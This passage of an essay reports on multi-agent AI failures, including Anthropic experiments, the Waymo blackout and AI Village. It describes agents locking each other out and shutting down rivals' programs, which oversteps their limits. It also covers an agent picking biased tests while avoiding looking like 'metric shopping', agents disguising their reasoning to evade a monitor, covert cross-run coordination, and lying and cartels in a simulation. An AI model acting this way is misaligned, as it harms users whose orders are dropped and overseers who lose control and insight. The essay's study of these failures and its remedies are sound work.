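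The agents couldn't have satisfied everyone, but they could have avoided the fight by finding out who else was using the server and asking a person which order to follow.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

| Ending | What it means |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to go on |
| Truce | All three agreed to stop, or to settle the matter another way |
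| Not settled | The conflict had no resolution by the end |

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. When agents reached a truce, it was usually because they had realised that the others were following different instructions. They then removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in, and some left written apologies.

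The 98% figure offers limited reassurance because it describes only how the episodes ended. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the other agents out before making peace. On a live service, a truce might come too late to undo the damage. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at tasks don't necessarily coordinate better, and can use force sooner.

### A fight that nobody planned

Anthropic designed the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use. In June 2026, it described one such case from its internal traffic. Several Mythos 5 agents were working on maths problems, and a fault in the setup sometimes started them in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on how many requests they could make. Many of them shut down other agents' programs and tried to protect their own by disguising them or launching decoys.

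These agents did not have incompatible orders, and each could have solved its own problem if they had shared the folder sensibly. This was therefore a purer coordination failure than the conflict over languages.

Some of the agents also misunderstood why their programs kept stopping. They thought a safety filter was scanning their private reasoning for keywords, so they decided to reason in what they called a "disguised vocabulary". An accident between agents can therefore make their reasoning harder to monitor, even when they have nothing to hide.

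Anthropic calls such fights very rare and had observed only this one when it published the account. This is weak evidence about how often they happen elsewhere, because agents at other companies share machines and files in different ways.

### How sensible retries exhaust a shared resource

Agents can also do harm without hostility. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon flooded it with programs that retried 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

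This can happen even when every agent acts sensibly. Suppose a system can do 1,000 units of work a minute. Running a job takes 10 units, and refusing a request takes 1.

1. Ten agents each send 10 requests a minute. The system runs all 100 jobs.
2. A brief fault makes it refuse some requests. One agent starts to send requests more often, which gets more of its jobs through.
3. The other agents see more refusals, so they send more requests too.
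4. Each agent is now sending 90 requests a minute. The system spends most of its capacity on refusals and runs only about 11 jobs.
5. At 100 requests each, refusals take up all the capacity and no jobs run.

An agent that slows down by itself makes things better for the others and worse for itself. If one agent in step 4 went back to 10 requests, the system could run 20 jobs a minute instead of 11. But that agent would go from about one job a minute to one every four minutes. The group needs a rule that applies to everyone. (This is the reverse of a deadlock, where every agent waits.)

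Anthropic didn't report how many jobs its system could have run, so the figure of 117 doesn't show how much capacity the agents wasted. Copies of one model are probably especially prone to this problem because they tend to act alike.

### Robotaxis in a blackout

One of the best-documented recent cases of this kind in a deployed system involves self-driving cars, which are not language-model agents but do run the same software across a fleet. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply.

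Asking is sensible for any one car, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars stopped at junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion.

Backlogs like this can appear suddenly. If remote workers can answer 10 requests a minute and the cars send 8, nobody waits long. But if the cars send 12, the backlog grows by 2 a minute. After an hour, 120 requests are waiting and a new one waits 12 minutes for an answer.

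In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some were due to ordinary traffic or other causes. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

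### Does anyone notice in time?

A defender of the limit argument could reply that accidents like these are local and quickly noticed, whereas a competent conspiracy would be hard to notice. This reply has some merit, since an operator would struggle to overlook 2.4 million requests, and Waymo suspended its service about an hour after requests began to surge.

But the problem continued after it was noticed. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service at 5:55. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders and spent most of the call time on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

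The harm also reached people who had nothing to do with Waymo. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. SFMTA cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. But it also thinks staff recorded far fewer incidents than took place, because they were busy with the emergency.

Reid and colleagues describe a quiet failure in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no such list. Each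 spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

In this case people noticed the mistake but couldn't correct it by telling the agents. Other agents are not a reliable check either. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a bad first plan was the best predictor of failure and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes.

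Even an obvious failure can be hard to trace. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that comes from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. No single request overloaded the job queue, so an investigator looking for the agent at fault wouldn't find one.

The reply is stronger about the size of the harm. None of these accidents came close to a catastrophe, and a deliberate attack, unlike an accident, can be planned to cause the worst outcome. How much damage an accident can do depends on what people let agents control.

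### The same skills serve accidents and plots

To prevent these accidents, agents must work out what other agents want, share their own plans, and keep agreements. They would need the same skills to collude.

In several of Anthropic's episodes, Mythos 5 agents called a truce and agreed to test which language's version performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' orders. This was far better than sabotage, but the agents had made a binding agreement among themselves to set aside what two of the three users had asked for.

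Copies of Mythos 5 have also coordinated when nobody wanted them to. Anderson reports that in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, they used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. So a model that reliably makes peace isn't necessarily safe to put in a group, though this doesn't prove that the same ability produced both the peacemaking and the unwanted coordination.

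Anderson explains why developers can't easily train for one outcome and not the other. Rewarding agents for teamwork may make them too ready to go along with a group, as in the July 2026 incident. It also rewards short messages, which people may find harder to read. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution may teach agents to claim credit for others' work or hide their own work so nobody can take it.

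Training agents to stand up to one another has problems too. After Anthropic gave Claude some training in business and in resisting hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals, refused refunds and formed illegal cartels in a simulated contest between businesses. This behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Adding a monitor that penalises bad behaviour isn't a full solution, because agents that still benefit from it have a reason to do it more subtly.

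### Which remedies help with both?

Operators can prevent some accidents without making agents better at negotiating. In the job queue, they could limit how many requests the system accepts from each agent. The limit has to apply to each agent separately, because a shared limit gave the maths agents something to fight over. Separate limits would also slow down colluding agents that need the same resource.

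Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, although it expects the results to depend on the agents' instructions and motives. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes official channels as a way to observe agents, which otherwise tend to improvise their own. Agents could also collude through an official channel, as Anthropic's simulated sellers did through a public price list, but the operator would know where to look. Written rules also need enforcement. In Google DeepMind's maths evaluation, some of its 100 agents cheated even though the company had forbidden it.

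Fixed roles prevent accidents if they come with separate files and separate permissions. Describing the roles alone did little in Anthropic's game-building experiment. But narrow roles can also hide a harmful purpose from the agents, as they did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

Restricting permissions seems the safest choice, because it works whether agents are confused or colluding. At least some of the agents in the language experiment had full control of the shared server, so they could lock one another out. Reid and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the authority its task requires and rechecking that authority at every sensitive step. They also recommend recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, which would have distinguished Sonnet's empty file from a real list. Saving earlier versions lets an operator undo damage inside the system, but not harm outside it,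 such as the ambulance's delay.

Asking a person one question would have settled the fight over languages. Referring problems to a person works best when they are rare and arrive one at a time, but copies in the same situation tend to ask for help at the same time. It does much less against collusion, since colluding agents have no reason to ask.

Waymo has since changed its system to alert staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. The company can also mark a whole area as blacked out, which tells every car there about the outage and reduces the number of requests. One decision can then replace hundreds, but if it is wrong, every car in the area will act on the same mistake.
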